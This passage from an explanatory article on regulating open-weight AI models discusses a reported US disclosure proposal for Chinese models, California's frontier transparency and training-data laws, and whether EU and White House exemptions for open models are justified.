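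AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November the administration was considering a milder measure, which would require American companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models. This would discourage use without forbidding it. A company that had fine-tuned a Qwen model would then need to know its base model to comply with the disclosure rule as well as the license.

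No licence protects a user from government restrictions on using a model. When DeepSeek releases a model under the MIT licence, it gives permission under its own rights, but a government can still forbid or limit the use.

### California's rules

California's main AI laws have no comparable exemption for open models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and disclose critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers its duties.

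Since January 2026, a separate California law has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. It exempts some security and defence systems but not open source. A university that publishes a small image generator under Apache-2.0 may therefore have to give Californians a data summary, even though the model is too small for the EU's duties to apply.

From January 2027, a 2025 amendment to the California AI Transparency Act will also bar sites that host model weights for download from knowingly offering a system without the hidden marking that the Act requires. The state can enforce this rule against a few large sites instead of thousands of individual developers. But people who already have the weights can still remove the marking, and smaller sites abroad may ignore the law.

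### Whether open models deserve lighter duties

The EU's main argument for the exemptions is that open models support research and economic growth, and that publishing them already provides transparency. Lighter duties also help small developers. A university or volunteer group that gives a model away earns nothing from it to pay for lawyers or a representative in Brussels, so it may not publish if compliance costs too much.

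The claim about transparency is only partly convincing. Anyone can run and test an open-weight model, so its developer has less need to describe its behaviour to each business customer. But the exemption also removes the duty to document training and testing for the authorities, and no one can reconstruct that information from the weights. The Commission recognises this problem for training data, so it still requires the summary and the copyright policy. Requiring a short record of the training process and test results as well would be consistent with this. The Commission can request information from an exempt provider, but the provider may not have kept good records.

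An exemption also gives companies a reason to stretch the term "open source". The EU limits this by listing license terms that disqualify a model, so Meta gains nothing under the Act from calling Llama 4 open. The White House framework is easier to abuse if it exempts any downloadable model, since a company could avoid testing by publishing the weights of a model it would otherwise have kept closed.

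The critics' case is strongest on safety testing. Because a developer can't take back released weights, testing before release is more valuable for a capable open model than for a closed one. The White House's approach is defensible only while open models remain clearly less dangerous than the closed models it tests, and in cybersecurity they have trailed by months rather than years. The EU's approach is better because developers of systemic-risk models keep their duties whatever licence they use. Its threshold is crude, though, because training methods keep improving and a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could become dangerous. The rule would then help only if the Commission noticed the model and designated it before release.
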